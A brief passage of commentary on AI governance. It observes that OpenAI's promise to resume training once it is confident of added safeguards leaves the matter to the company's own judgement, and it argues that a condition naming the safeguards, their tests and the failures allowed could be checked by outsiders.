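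OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement. Outsiders could check a condition that named the safeguards, the tests they have to pass and the number of failures allowed.
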